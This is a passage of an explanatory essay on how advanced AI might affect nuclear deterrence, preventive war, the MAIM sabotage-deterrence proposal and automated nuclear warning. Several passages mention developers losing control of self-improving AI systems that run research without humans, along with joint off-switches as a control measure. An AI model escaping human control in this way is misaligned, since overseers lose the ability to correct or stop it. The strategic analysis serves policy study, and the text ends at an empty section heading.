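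Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how costs might fall. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales took 21 to 22 per cent, and production took the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80 per cent to reach the tenfold reduction he describes. He thinks this is possible because much of the price of parts covers design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can sell for more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. This argument is reasonable for components made in small numbers, but less so for propellant, metal and test flights.

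Interceptors in orbit also circle the Earth continuously, so most are out of range when a missile takes off, which is one reason Pimpale's scheme needs around 100,000 of them. If only one in fifty is within range, each extra missile that a rival can launch from the same region requires fifty more interceptors. At $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $5 million, compared with $1 million for the missile. Such a shield makes more sense against a few surviving missiles than against a rival that can keep adding more.

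### How certain an attacker would have to be

A disarming strike has to succeed against nearly every weapon at once. If an attacker has the same probability $p$ of destroying each of $n$ targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is $p^n$. The table applies this formula to invented cases.

| Targets | Chance of destroying each | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
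|---|---|---|---|
| 200 silos and launchers | 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 200 silos and launchers | 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 200 silos and launchers | 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 4 submarines at sea | 95% | 0.2 | 81% |

Numbers protect the land-based forces even against an excellent attack. Submarines get much less of this protection because few are at sea at any time. Britain normally keeps only one on patrol, so an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking it would have the same chance of success. But one missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. An attacker with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each of the 200 land targets and a 95 per cent chance of sinking each of the four submarines would still have about a one-in-three chance of facing retaliation.

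In reality the outcomes would not be independent, because one flaw could spoil the attack on many targets at once. If every failure came from a single cause, such as a new type of dummy that the attacker's AI could not recognise, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of success against each target would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 200 and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. Shared failures therefore make complete success much more likely than the table suggests, but they also make failure far worse, which an attacker looking only at the average number of targets destroyed would miss.

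An attacker would have trouble finding out how reliable its AI system was. To be 95 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A navy might learn a good deal by practising following submarines in peacetime, but it could not rehearse destroying all of them along with the silos, launchers and command posts, while the other side used countermeasures it had saved for a war. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A president who attacked on that basis would be risking the country on the system being right.

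Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a disarming strike would have to be. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remainder could still devastate the United States. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic view in which even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect. American policy has long put more value on limiting damage. Its supporters see a very large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, and think that being able to limit damage makes American threats more credible. On their view, AI could change the balance of power without making a disarming strike certain to succeed.

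### A surprise attack and a short lead

Pimpale considers an attack "out of the blue" the most feasible kind, because in peacetime Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers in known garrisons and only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders might need more than fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. The attacker would then have to find only the submarines on patrol.

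A government worried about this danger could send more submarines to sea and move some launchers out of their garrisons. This would take time, and Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI produces a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build the means for a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, though he expects self-improving AI to widen any lead. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have similar AI long before the United States had finished building the means for such a strike.

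A state would probably also notice a rival building 100,000 interceptors, since nobody can launch that many in secret, although Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as a data centre in space. A breakthrough in analysing data that a state already collects would be much harder to detect. For example, the United States could use new software on old satellite images to track Chinese launchers, and China might have no reason to change how it hid them.

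Much faster progress would make all these estimates less reliable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if superintelligence planned them. They are less sure that people can judge this, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Winter-Levy argues against such claims that superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, and that armed forces take a long time to absorb new technology. Slow adoption is a less dependable obstacle than physics, because a frightened government may quickly change how its armed forces work.

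### Fear before vulnerability

A state can start acting as if it might lose its second strike even while that capability remains intact. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Lonergan adds that AI capabilities are hard to display because governments have reasons to keep them secret and even their designers cannot fully explain what the systems do. A state that could not disarm its rival would therefore struggle to prove it.

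The rival would then have several ways to protect itself, but most of them increase some other danger. It could build more warheads, which its neighbours would have to match. It could let junior commanders fire without orders from the capital, in case an attack cut them off, but that makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Driving launchers faster and using the radio less would make them harder to find but cause more accidents. The rival could also plan to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming warheads land. This protects the missiles in silos, but a false alarm could then be fatal. Rendall and colleagues think that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

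Nuclear powers are already taking some of these steps. In its December 2025 report on China, the Pentagon estimated that the country had a little over 600 warheads in 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Vandenbroeck repeats a projection of up to 1,500 by 2035. China has built about 320 new silos in three fields, and the Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them hold missiles and that China is working towards launch on warning.

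President Putin presented Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018 as answers to American missile defence, and he announced tests of both in October 2025. The United States is planning Golden Dome, a defence system with interceptors in space. Winter-Levy says such a system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

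The limits on this competition have also weakened. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Adamopoulos (2025), in *Strategic Trends 2025*, had already described old restraints eroding as new nuclear rivalries converged. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, China, Russia and the United States are now adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure without agreeing on what human control of it means in practice.

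Advanced AI did not cause most of this. China was digging its silos by 2021, and Russia began work on its new weapons well before that. China may also want a larger arsenal for prestige, or to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan. But the record suggests how states react when they worry about accurate weapons and missile defence, and fear of AI would encourage the same reactions. That fear may also make states less willing to disarm. Lieber and Press argue that cutting nuclear weapons while sensors and interceptors improve leaves an attacker with fewer targets and more ways to hit them. Schelling similarly thought equal limits on weapons were safer when they were high.

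### Dominance, war or agreement

According to a LawAI commentary, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AI undermines deterrence, the world will be in grave danger whoever wins.

The evidence so far suggests that nuclear forces would survive, at least if the arsenals are among the largest and AI progresses gradually. A state that fell behind in AI could then still protect what it cared about most. Winter-Levy observes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet still cannot make it give up things it considers vital. The thousandfold growth Drexler describes might similarly make one country vastly richer without letting it dictate to a nuclear rival. That would give the weaker side one less reason to panic. Governments would also feel less of the pressure that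 Drexler expects to push them towards verified defence, since they could keep relying on the nuclear threats they make now.

If second strikes did fail, cooperation would be only one of several possible results. The leading state might make demands that its rival could not refuse, or it might attack. The rival might also attack first while it still could. Pimpale also considers a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that each side uses for military research. He doubts that the leading state would sign a treaty that mainly helped its rival. Two governments would have more reason to agree before they knew which of them would lead, because either might end up needing the protection.

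Even so, neither state could easily promise to keep the agreement after pulling ahead. A government that foresaw this could decide that stopping its rival's AI programme early was its best chance of staying safe.

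## Preventive attack and the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but nothing forces it to honour them once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Its rival may therefore attack now, even though both would do better if the rival could rely on the promise. In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Robert Powell argued that several other explanations of war come down to this one. The danger arises when power shifts quickly and the shift is large relative to what the two sides save by not fighting.

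### Why a declining state might attack

The following figures are illustrative and come from neither Fearon nor Powell. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 1 today and 9 in the future. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it. If it waits and fights later, its chance falls to 20 per cent. War costs each side 1, so attacking now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

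If the declining state waits, its rival can give it at most all of today's stake, which is 1. Later, the rival could expect 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 from a war and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 9 − 6.2 = 2.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 2.8 = 3.8, which is less than attacking now is worth, so the declining state attacks.

A war today leaves both states worse off than an agreement would. The rival expects only 3 from war, so it would willingly promise to share the future stake equally, which would give it 4.5 and the declining state 5.5. But the declining state knows that the rival could get 6.2 by fighting once it was stronger, so it can't rely on the promise.

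In general, let $T$ be today's stake and $F$ the future one, let $p$ and $q$ be the declining state's chances of winning now and later, and let $c$ be the cost of war to each side. The declining state attacks when

$$p(T+F) - c > T + qF + c.$$

The left side is the value of attacking now, and the right side is the most the state can get by waiting. The table varies everything except today's stake and the chances of winning.

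| Future stake | Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | It attacks |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 7.8 | A peaceful bargain is possible |
| 90 | 1 | 53.6 | 20 | It attacks |

Peace becomes possible when war is more destructive, as deterrence theorists would expect. But a larger prize makes the problem worse, which poses a difficulty for Drexler's argument. The declining state loses 1.2 by waiting when the future is worth 9, and 33.6 when it is worth 90.

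This result assumes linear utility, so the ninetieth unit of the prize is worth as much as the first. If returns diminish, as Drexler assumes, a government might prefer a guaranteed fifth of an enormous prize to a gamble on all of it. The result also assumes that war would not destroy any of the prize. If war, whether fought now or later, would destroy more than about 27 per cent of the future stake of 90, the declining state could do better by waiting.

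### How far AI would shift power

Japanese leaders reasoned similarly in 1941, when they expected their fleet to fall further behind the American one each year. Whether a nuclear power would reason this way about AI depends on how far its chances would fall. Fearon himself doubts they would fall far enough, for reasons he gives in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

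Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, war between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Fearon expects nuclear forces to survive, so better drones or a far larger economy would not change this. In the formula, AI would do little to reduce $q$ when a state's survival was at stake, and $c$ would be enormous. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival developing advanced AI first does not justify extreme measures, including attacks.

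Fearon does think AI could affect smaller disputes. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A commitment problem could therefore arise over Taiwan even if neither power could threaten the other's existence. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders in most conventional fighting, because attackers have to cross open ground.

Even if Fearon is right, governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, so a state might attack to stop a breakthrough that was never possible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* offers some evidence that expectations matter. It describes an exercise in which China reached artificial general intelligence before any American company. The more durable the players thought China's advantage would be,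 the more seriously they considered responses that could destabilise US-China relations. Economists cannot yet say whether such an advantage would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* contrasts the view that rivals would imitate the leader and catch up with the view that the leader could entrench its position permanently.

There are a few historical precedents. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but unlike the United States and China, neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

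### The MAIM proposal

The best-known plan for managing this danger would turn the threat of preventive attack into a system of deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They predict that if any state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds.

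*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power, perhaps by finding its rivals' submarines or building a missile defence that works. The likeliest route is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Its example is 10,000 copies of a system, each working 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and an initial one-month lead could grow into ten months' worth of research.

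Rivals would have a second reason to intervene, because the developers might lose control of their AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a recursion at full speed would probably lead to such a loss of control. Other states therefore have reason to fear for their survival whether the project succeeds or fails.

Hendrycks and colleagues' remaining premise is that sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. They argue that the most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which are visible from above and cannot withstand hypersonic missiles, and that the companies running them guard their secrets badly. They therefore think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not their governments recognise it. They suggest a series of increasingly severe actions.

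| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their phones and offices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, quietly degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, attacking data centres or their power plants through computer networks |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

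Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state acts first to stop an AI project before it is finished, so MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate after it is attacked.

Several of the proposed safeguards aim to keep sabotage from turning into war. Each side would make clear in advance what it would do at each stage, so that the other did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger attack. Both would improve their cyberweapons so that they had less need of missiles. They would build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify the centres, much as the superpowers once agreed to limit missile defences. The threat of sabotage would give each side leverage to demand inspections, which would help it tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a chatbot. Eventually the two sides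 might build joint off-switches.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three steps and estimates the chance of each. It assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead. Delaney gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to be disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, and multiplying them gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance overall, even though each step is more likely than not.

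### Recognising a bid for dominance

A state can sabotage a dangerous project only if it knows about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, which are relatively easy to count, may be a poor guide to how close a rival is to superintelligence. Better algorithms also matter and are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for much less money than comparable American ones, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many companies, often at several sites, while their rivals tried to mislead them.

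A state that misses a rival's bid for dominance may end up at the rival's mercy, while one that mistakes a new commercial cloud service for a bid may start a war. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that two of a rival's 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of bids but mistakes 5 per cent of ordinary projects for bids. On average, it will flag 1.8 bids and 4.9 ordinary projects, so nearly three out of four alarms will be false.

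Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent sent to check on a rival's progress can bring back the rival's discoveries. Each government would have reason to see the other's monitoring as theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They propose inspections and regular communication to reduce mistakes. They also reject the worry that a recursion might be over within days, because most projections suggest it would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

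Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that governments would worry about hidden AI projects even without it. But MAIM asks governments to prepare attacks and make it known that they will use them, so a mistaken alarm is more likely to lead to sabotage. Whether the plan reduces the danger overall depends on whether inspections begin before sabotage becomes routine.

### Where to draw the line

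Even a government with excellent intelligence would have to decide how much AI progress by a rival was too much to allow. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, treats this as the plan's main weakness. Companies are automating their research a little at a time, and no single step looks like a bid for dominance. A rival could keep taking small steps, none of them worth a war, until others could no longer stop it.

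Developers also have trouble predicting what a model will be able to do. Training it to write better software may also make it better at AI research, and developers can extend its abilities after training by giving it new tools. If they cannot predict when a system will cross the line, a foreign government is unlikely to be able to.

Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They add that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Governments could clarify their positions in regular talks, and if those failed, a minor act of sabotage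 would show a state that it had gone too far.

The comparison with cyberattacks on infrastructure only partly works. A government may be unsure exactly what would provoke its enemy, but it knows whether it has blacked out a city, whereas it may not know whether its own companies have gone from using AI as an assistant to letting AI run the research. This is particularly likely if the companies have reason to play it down. A line at full automation also comes very late. MIRI points out that there might be almost no time between permissible software development and a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal.

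### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

In military deterrence, denial works best when the attacker is almost certain to fail. MIRI doubts that sabotage of AI projects could come close to that certainty. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice a problem and could return to an earlier saved version. Damaging the hardware would also be difficult, because it comes in different types and belongs to different organisations. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both down but stopped neither. MIRI acknowledges that these games are a small sample.

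Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state has little reason to give up its AI programme for fear that a rival will destroy it. The state loses the programme in either case, but by continuing it at least has a chance of success.

Some invented numbers show how demanding this makes deterrence by denial. Suppose that a successful bid is worth $G$, a failed one costs $K$, and sabotage works with probability $s$. The bid is not worth making if

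$$s > \frac{G}{G+K}.$$

If a state would gain 100 from a successful AI project and lose only the 5 it spent on a failed one, sabotage has to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. If the rival also punished the attempt by other means, raising the loss from failure to 50, sabotage would have to work only more than 67 per cent of the time. MIRI therefore expects that MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets other than AI, which are more dangerous to carry out.

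Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that is determined to race. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. It might choose less risky methods if its rivals reserved their worst threats for a recursion. And if it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know that it was determined to race.

Delay may also matter more than the critics suggest, because a rival's fear depends on the gap between the two sides. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. Sabotage that delayed American developers by six months while Chinese developers continued would have closed that gap. But if both sides sabotaged each other equally, as in the tabletop exercises, both would slow down and the gap would remain. This would give researchers more time to make AI safe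 but would not reassure the weaker side much.

### Protecting the data centres

A state could also try to protect its AI from attack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers might train a model underground or across many scattered sites. Developers can also rebuild destroyed data centres and train elsewhere in the meantime. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of protecting AI projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

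Hendrycks and colleagues argue that protection on this scale is impractical. Building underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines and adding more later would be difficult. Spies could still get in, and a rival could attack during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that money and time spent on protection would leave less for the race.

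These points are convincing for the near future. They are weaker for a state that expects to win permanent dominance, because several hundred billion dollars would be a small price for that. AI could also make the work cheaper or reduce the computing power a dangerous project needs.

Deliberately keeping data centres vulnerable creates its own problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends security strong enough to stop well-financed terrorists but not the most capable states. Delaney draws the same conclusion for anyone who favours MAIM. But a Chinese agent who can corrupt an American model can probably steal it too, as can a similarly skilled agent from anywhere else. Companies would have to leave their most valuable property exposed for the sake of international stability, and their shareholders might object.

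The vulnerability may not be mutual either. According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, which have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. If China could sabotage American projects much more easily than the reverse, MAIM would mostly restrain the United States. A country with little AI of its own would also have little to lose from tit-for-tat sabotage. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has no other way to compete.

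### Retaliation

Sabotage might also provoke the war it was supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that the risk of nuclear retaliation was worse than American superintelligence and do nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same ambiguous threat to show that deterrence can work without clear lines. If the threat deters rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also deter them from attacking the power plants that supply American data centres.

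Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They accept that few people see it this way yet, but they expect opinion to change, as it did on mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that MAIM does not require a state to survive a first strike and retaliate, or even to know who attacked it, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever causes the failure.

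That may be true of the decision to start a project, but it is less helpful once sabotage has begun. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to understand the other's actions, but they also recommend attacks that are hard to distinguish from the ordinary faults of AI training. If developers mistake sabotage for a fault, their government won't know it is being warned to back down, and if they mistake a fault for sabotage, their government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Open attacks would be a clearer warning, but a proud government would find them harder to ignore.

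Delaney thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating China, so Washington might negotiate. It could save face by saying it had slowed AI development out of concern for safety. But he thinks hawks might regard any concession as weakness. A deal would be easier if China slowed its own AI at the same time. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, it would almost invite retaliation.

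### RAND's alternatives

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a way to make a preventive attack less attractive without keeping AI projects vulnerable. The strategy draws on the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks, so that rivals would have less reason to attempt them. It would also prepare to counter new weapons that a rival might develop with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

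This is close to the opposite of MAIM, under which states would not fortify their data centres. Schelling's reasoning about missiles seems to favour resilience, because a state gains little by attacking weapons that will survive. But a missile in a strong silo only deters, while a data centre that can withstand attack also keeps producing whatever advantage its owner's rivals fear. If those rivals believed this advantage would eventually be decisive, they might attack before the protection was complete.

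Defences against AI-enabled weapons, the other half of the strategy, address this fear more directly, because a state that could cope with its rival's new weapons would have less to lose by falling behind. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces will survive, both powers already have the most important defence of this kind, and resilience looks safer than agreeing to remain open to sabotage. If he is wrong, the weaker side would have to decide whether it trusted its defences enough to let the stronger side keep advancing.

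Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances to resilience, and presents the combination as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This approach is subject to the commitment problem, because a leading state could give assurances sincerely and abandon them after a change of government.

RAND has also published a mathematical model in which each country weighs the expected benefits of being first against the risks of speeding up. According to a RAND newsletter, the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma, each racing because it fears that slowing down would give the other an advantage. They could also conclude that the risks of racing outweigh the benefits of being first.

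A simple game shows how the danger of the technology can change the outcome. The numbers are invented and are not RAND's. If both states hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 20. If both race, neither gains an advantage. Each state that races also creates a danger, such as a loss of control, that lowers both states' payoffs by $r$.

| Danger created by each state that races ($r$) | What each state does |
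|---|---|
| 5 | Races whatever the other does, though both would be better off holding back |
| 15 | Holds back if it expects the other to, and otherwise races |
| 25 | Holds back whatever the other does |

If the danger is 5, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 15, they are in Jervis's stag hunt, where each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. At 25, neither needs a promise from the other to hold back. Convincing both governments that superintelligence is dangerous could therefore do as much for peace as a threat of sabotage, if the danger is real. But if only one government is convinced, it will hold back while the other races.

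### Sabotage as a means of enforcing agreements

In the same game, suppose that the danger is 5 and that sabotage would subtract another 6 from the payoff of any state that raced. Racing alone would then be worth −1 instead of 5, so a state that expected its rival to hold back would hold back too. But a state that expected its rival to race would still race, since its payoff would be −16 if it raced and −25 if it held back. The threat of sabotage therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and the two states still need some way to convince each other that they are holding back.

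Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM in much this way. They describe its tools as scaffolding for enforceable agreements, and doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt to AI development unless they could detect a violation and stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the standoff as temporary. While it lasted, states would have a reason to accept inspections, which would protect their harmless projects from sabotage. Leaders who were growing rich from AI might then see more to gain from economic ties. The powers could eventually develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

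MAIM resembles Drexler's coercive cooperation, but it relies on threats, while Drexler prefers warnings. His plan would also end with each side able to defend itself, whereas MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable until they trust the inspections.

MIRI argues that the plan for starting inspections is circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage if its rival crosses a line, but without inspections it cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. The state could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but governments have good reason to resist such blackmail. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because ordinary spying could reveal enough to start negotiations. Even so, states would need some cooperation before their threats became reliable enough to enforce further cooperation.

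An agreement backed by sabotage could ease the commitment problem, because the weaker state would not have to rely on the stronger one's promises. In the first example, where the future is worth 9 and war costs 1, the declining state attacks because its chance of winning will fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If it could use sabotage to keep that chance at 40 per cent, waiting would be worth up to 5.6 and attacking only 5, so the two states could settle peacefully.

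As the prize grows, a smaller shift in power is enough to cause war. When the future is worth 9, peace is possible as long as the declining state's chance does not fall below 33 per cent. When it is worth 90, the chance cannot fall below about 57 per cent, so even a slight shift is enough. An agreement about a technology with such large rewards would therefore have to take effect before either side had much of a lead. MIRI also favours restrictions at an earlier stage, but because outsiders can observe chip factories and large concentrations of computing power more easily than research. It accepts that stopping AI development this early would delay other benefits of advanced AI, and these include much of the wealth that Drexler hopes will persuade rivals to cooperate.

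## AI in a crisis: simulations, accidents and US-China agreements

A government that attacked to stop a rival's AI programme would be choosing war. AI could also contribute to a war that neither side wanted, by giving leaders a false warning or bad advice, or by carrying out a response before they could stop it.

### From warning to launch

Armed forces could use AI to detect an apparent attack, interpret intelligence about an enemy's preparations, suggest responses to leaders, or respond automatically. AI may also affect nuclear decisions indirectly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The strategy relies on AI to sort and analyse incoming information, and one of its aims is to include the nuclear command system. Software bought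 to speed up conventional operations could therefore influence what a president is told about a nuclear threat.

The best-known false warning from a machine came in September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than the five missiles on his screen.

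Some arithmetic shows why his scepticism made sense. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack. If $a$ is the chance of an attack on a given day and $f$ is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{a}{a+f(1-a)}.$$

The table applies this to invented rates.

| Chance of an attack that day | One false alarm in 1,000 days | One false alarm in 10,000 days |
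|---|---|---|
| One in a million (peacetime) | 0.1% | 1% |
| One in a thousand (crisis) | 50% | 91% |

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, a peacetime alarm would still almost certainly be false. In a crisis, about one alarm in eleven would still be false, which is few enough that a watch officer might stop questioning them. Nobody could be sure of the false-alarm rate either. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train the system on simulated attacks, because there are so few real ones, and that an enemy might hack or fool it.

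The main precedent for automated response is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to retaliate if the country's leaders were killed. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack, it would contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Such a system could give leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they would know that retaliation would follow even if they died. But it could also mistake a breakdown in communications for their deaths.

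A state might also automate retaliation to make its threats more convincing, since automation could commit it to carrying them out, as Schelling thought a threat required. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

### Which states would take the risk

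Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate dangerously will depend mainly on its confidence in its second strike. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from a system that reacts faster but might fail. In 2016, for example, the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command said he wanted the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew, particularly for nuclear missions. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could also find automation tempting. Authoritarian rulers have a further motive, because automation makes them less reliant on people who might refuse an order or join a coup.

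If this is right, a state that believed AI had exposed its submarines and mobile launchers might create a second danger by handing more of its response to AI.

Perimeter complicates the argument slightly, because the Soviet Union built it despite having thousands of warheads. Soviet leaders seem to have worried that an attack would kill them before they could give an order. A state may therefore need to trust its command system as well as its weapons before it feels safe without automation. Horowitz presents his claim as a prediction to be tested in the coming years.

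Armed forces also have their own reasons for caution, since they want weapons that work and that they can control. But people often misjudge new technology. Horowitz expects them to trust AI too much at first, too little after some disappointments, and about the right amount once they have more experience.

Trusting automated aids too much can cause mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people doing a monitoring task performed worse with a very reliable but imperfect aid than with none. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when other instruments correctly showed it was wrong. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe contributed to attacks on friendly aircraft. A future officer in Petrov's position might similarly defer to a system that had been right for years.

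Too little trust can also be dangerous. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones that were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. Officers who ignored a reliable AI system might act on an alarm that it had identified as false. But Horowitz thinks a little excess distrust could be useful in missile warning, as a safeguard against relying too heavily on the machine.

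### Three models in 21 nuclear crises

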